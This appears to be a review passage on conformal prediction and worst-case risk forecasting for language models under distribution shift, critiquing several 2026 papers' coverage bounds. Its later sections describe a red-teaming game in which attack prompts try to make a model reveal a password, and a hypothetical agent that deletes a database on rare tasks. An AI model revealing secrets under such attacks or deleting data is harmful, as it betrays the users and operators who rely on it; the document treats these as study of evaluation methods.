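In the preprint *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) give a numerical distance for each new domain they test. Their method trains a language model by having it answer each problem several times and reinforcing the better answers. To save computation, the method stops generating answers to a problem once a conformal prediction set contains only one answer.

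Their coverage bound is the target minus the total variation (TV) between calibration and test data, minus 1/(n + 1) for n calibration problems. They calibrated a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with a target of 88%. They measured coverage on harder mathematics and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column of the table adds the smallest TV that could explain the measured drop in coverage, ignoring sampling error.

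| Test data | Reported TV | Coverage bound | Measured coverage | TV, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% | – |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% | 0.043 |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% | 0.111 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% | 0.175 |

Measured coverage exceeded the bound in every row, but this is weak evidence for the distances because any larger distance would also have passed this test.

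Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the total variation (TV) distances from three features: how often the model solves the problems, how much the length of its responses varies, and how many words the prompts share with the calibration prompts. They give no confidence bound and do not explain how they converted the features into a TV distance. Even a perfect estimate from these features would be only a lower bound on the TV distance between the full examples.

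The true TV between GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond prompts is probably far higher than 0.29. If it were 0.29, even the best classifier would misclassify 35.5% of questions from an equal mix of the two. Most readers could tell a grade-school word problem from a graduate science question almost every time. A classifier with a 1% error rate would imply a TV of at least 0.98, which would put the coverage bound below zero.

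A smaller number could be valid if it bounded the TV between the score distributions, since coverage depends only on the scores. The coverage drop on GPQA-Diamond shows that this TV is at least 0.175, but nothing shows that it is below 0.29, so the reported distances cannot serve as upper bounds. Measuring how often the model solves the new problems also requires their correct answers, and someone with enough of them can recalibrate instead.

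There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. Fayyazi and colleagues report using 200 calibration questions and a separate test set of at least 200 for every benchmark, but GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions in total. They also report GSM8K coverage at the same point in training as both 87.9% against a target of 88% and 83.8% against a target of 84%.

### Reweighting by closeness

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, avoid choosing a radius. They assume that the user has labelled questions from one domain and unlabelled prompts from the new one. Their method has four steps:

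1. Convert every prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers in the main experiments.
2. Train a classifier to tell the old prompts from the new ones, and use its output to estimate a likelihood ratio for each calibration prompt.
3. Weight each calibration score by this ratio, and add an infinite score whose weight equals the largest ratio among the calibration prompts.
4. Use the weighted 90% quantile as the threshold.

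Ordinary weighted conformal prediction weights the infinite score by the new prompt's own ratio. After a large shift, that ratio can be so large that the prediction set contains every possible answer. The replacement in step 3 makes this less likely, but it loses the exact guarantee that correct weights would provide under covariate shift.

The method still returns every answer when too few calibration prompts resemble the new ones, because the threshold becomes infinite. Lin and colleagues bound the infinite score's share of the total weight using the effective sample size. For a 90% target, their bounds imply that the threshold is always finite if the effective sample size is at least 81 and infinite if it is below 9. Between those values, whether the threshold is finite depends on the weights.

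Their coverage bound replaces the radius with other quantities that the user does not know. Suppose prompts with the same embedding have the same score distribution in both domains, and moving an embedding by one unit changes that distribution by at most L in TV. Under some independence conditions, coverage is then at least

1 − α − 2L × (average weighted distance between calibration and new embeddings).

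Without labels from the new domain, the user can estimate the average distance but not L. If the distance is 0.5 and L is 0.1, the bound allows coverage to fall from 90% to 80%. This form of the bound also allows coverage to fall when there is no shift, because two prompts from the same domain usually have different embeddings.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a version of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, with 17 subjects and six options per question. For each of 16 open models, they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs. With standard conformal prediction, every model fell well below the 90% coverage target on some pairs, and several missed it by varying amounts on more than half.

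Reweighting raised the median coverage of every model and made severe shortfalls less common, but it also made the prediction sets modestly larger. It helped most where standard conformal prediction had done worst, though some pairs still missed the target. Results were similar with three embedding models and three types of classifier, so they do not seem to depend on a particular choice of either. However, the language models were older ones such as Llama-2 and Falcon, and multiple-choice questions are much simpler than open conversations or agent tasks.

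The method cannot correct for a change in the right answer to the same prompt. After a country elects a new president, the question "Who is the president?" has a different answer but the same embedding. The new virus example has the same problem. Lin and colleagues leave tests of outdated knowledge to future work.

### Screening for AI-written text

A TV limit is especially demanding when the permitted error rate is low. In *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) study systems that may run several detectors on growing portions of a document before raising an alert. They calibrate on human-written documents so that the chance of ever flagging a new one is at most α. If the system is then used on documents by a different population of human authors, the false-alert rate can exceed α by at most the TV between the two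 populations of documents.

Suppose a school sets α at 1%. Second-language writers produced 5% of the calibration essays but produce 20% of the school's. Even if nothing else differs, the TV is at least 0.15, so the bound on false alerts is at least 16%. The actual rate could be much lower than that, but it could also be well above 1%, and Mandap and colleagues cite evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English writers.

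According to this preprint, the inequality becomes a numerical certificate only with a justified upper bound on the distance, and a small deployment sample does not supply such a bound for unrestricted documents. The earlier examples with tiny cells and rare codes show why. The preprint is purely theoretical, so it does not show how often its screening rules would catch AI-written text.

The school can avoid using the distance by testing the finished system directly on essays that it knows its own students wrote without AI. If none of 299 essays triggers a false alert, the school can be 95% confident that the false-alert rate is below 1%, by the same calculation that gave the minimum calibration sizes. The essays have to be an independent random sample of the writing that the system will check, and the result applies only while that population stays the same.

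### Recalibrating on the new domain

The preprint *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) recalibrates a mathematics model that may withhold its answer. The model writes one solution, and the score measures how low a probability the model gave the least likely tenth of the words and symbols in its final explanation and answer. The system submits the answer only if this score is below a threshold. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that the expected share of all problems with a wrong submission is at most a chosen limit, here 6.5%.

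A model with 8 billion parameters was trained on one set of problems, then tested on Omni-MATH, a harder set. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text) per solution, it gave wrong answers to 30.3% of the new problems. Calibration on labelled problems from Omni-MATH reduced this to 5.8%. A user can repeat the calibration for another domain with a few hundred labelled problems, without retraining the model.

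To meet the guarantee, the system withheld its answer on about 78% of the problems. It submitted correct answers to 16.6% and wrong answers to 5.8%, so about a quarter of the answers it submitted were wrong. The guarantee limits wrong submissions as a share of all problems, and it holds only if future problems are exchangeable with the new calibration set. If the mix of problems changes again, the user needs another set of labels or a shift radius.

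### When the worst case matters

All these methods limit the rate of fairly common errors. For an agent with access to payments or customer data, a single severe failure may matter more than thousands of small ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026, also a preprint) considers a failure that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million. An evaluation with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment with ten billion would contain about a hundred.

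They study a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues introduced in 2025. An evaluator gives each prompt a risk score, such as the probability that the model reveals a secret. The evaluator then plots the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fits a straight line, and extends it to estimate the score that one prompt in N will exceed in deployment.

The forecast assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that if the distributions differ, their one-in-N scores can be arbitrarily far apart for large enough N, no matter how small the KL divergence and Wasserstein distance between the distributions.

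For example, let N = 1,000,000, and suppose an agent's mistakes cost less than $1 on ordinary tasks, but on one rare kind of task it deletes a database, which costs $10,000. The rare kind has a probability of one in 2,000,000 in evaluation and one in 500,000 in deployment, and ordinary tasks are otherwise the same.

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tasks expected in a million | 0.5 | 2 |
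| Chance of at least one in a million | 39% | 86% |
| Cost that one task in a million reaches | Less than $1 | $10,000 |

The distances between the two distributions are tiny:

- KL: 0.0000013
- chi-squared: 0.00000225
- TV: 0.0000015
- Wasserstein, on the costs: at most 1.5 cents

The gap can grow even if these distances do not. If the rare failure costs $100 million and its probabilities are 10,000 times smaller, the Wasserstein distance is still at most 1.5 cents and the KL divergence is also 10,000 times smaller. The one-in-N cost, now with N equal to ten billion, rises from less than $1 to $100 million.

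A radius that suits average behaviour can therefore be almost useless for judging the worst case. In the first example, the average cost rises by at most 1.5 cents, and a shift of this chi-squared size could lower 90% coverage only to 89.94%. But the one-in-a-million cost reaches $10,000 at a chi-squared breakdown radius of only 0.00000025.

The same problem appears at a larger radius. A chi-squared radius of 0.01 can lower the coverage of a 90% set by at most 4.2 percentage points, but it allows the rare task to become 200 times as common, which raises the task's probability to about one in 10,000. The expected number of deletions in a million tasks would then rise from 0.5 to about 100.

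A limit on the likelihood ratio is more useful here. If no kind of task becomes more than u times as common, the one-in-N cost in deployment cannot exceed the one-in-uN cost in evaluation. In the example, u is 4, so the user needs the one-in-4,000,000 cost in evaluation, which is already $10,000. That cost is hard to measure because 61% of evaluations with a million tasks would contain no rare task. No finite u is valid if deployment includes a kind of task that had probability zero in evaluation.

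If a model completes a million independent tasks without a failure, the same calculation as for the essays gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about three in a million. Over a deployment of ten billion tasks, the expected number of failures could still be about 30,000 without any shift, and 120,000 if the failing tasks became four times as common.

### Making the worst case easier to forecast

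Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can fail on real prompts even when no one deliberately changes the distribution. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one random split, chosen because its error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

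To fix this, they train the model so that its highest risk scores follow the forecast line. At each training step, they split the prompts into a small evaluation set and a larger simulated deployment set, then change the model to reduce the forecast's error. Without a safeguard, this training could make the forecast more accurate by making the model more dangerous. In one run without the safeguard and with a fixed split, the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version therefore uses only the training signals that would lower a prompt's risk score.

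They tested this version on a game where a model must keep a password secret. Evaluation sets of 44 prompts usually contained none of the strongest attacks, which made up 0.32% of all prompts, while deployment sets of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and greatly lowered the highest probability of revealing a password. On the WildChat prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

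They also tested a shift by taking evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the others. This raised the untrained model's squared error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same split reduced the error about as much as it had without a shift. But the training sets had to include samples of the stronger attacks, so the result does not show that the method handles a shift for which the developer has no samples. The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the password game and its attacks were artificial.

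### What an evaluation of a deployed system could state

These five papers propose and test methods. None is an evaluation of a deployed system by its developer or a public institute, so they do not show whether such evaluations state a shift radius or an equivalent limit.

An equivalent could be a limit on the mix of prompts. Suppose 2% of the prompts to a chat assistant are deliberate attacks. The assistant fails on 5% of attacks and 0.1% of other prompts, so its overall failure rate is 0.2%. If these rates stay the same, the overall rate remains below 1% until attacks make up 18% of prompts. The shift from 2% to 18% attacks has a chi-squared divergence of 0.68. A shift that isn't limited to changing the mix could raise the failure rate to 1% with a divergence of only 0.016.

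The limit of 18% would be easier to monitor than a divergence if the developer can recognise attacks, but it holds only if attackers do not improve. If users share methods that raise the failure rate on attacks from 5% to 20%, the overall rate reaches 1% when attacks make up only 4.5% of prompts.
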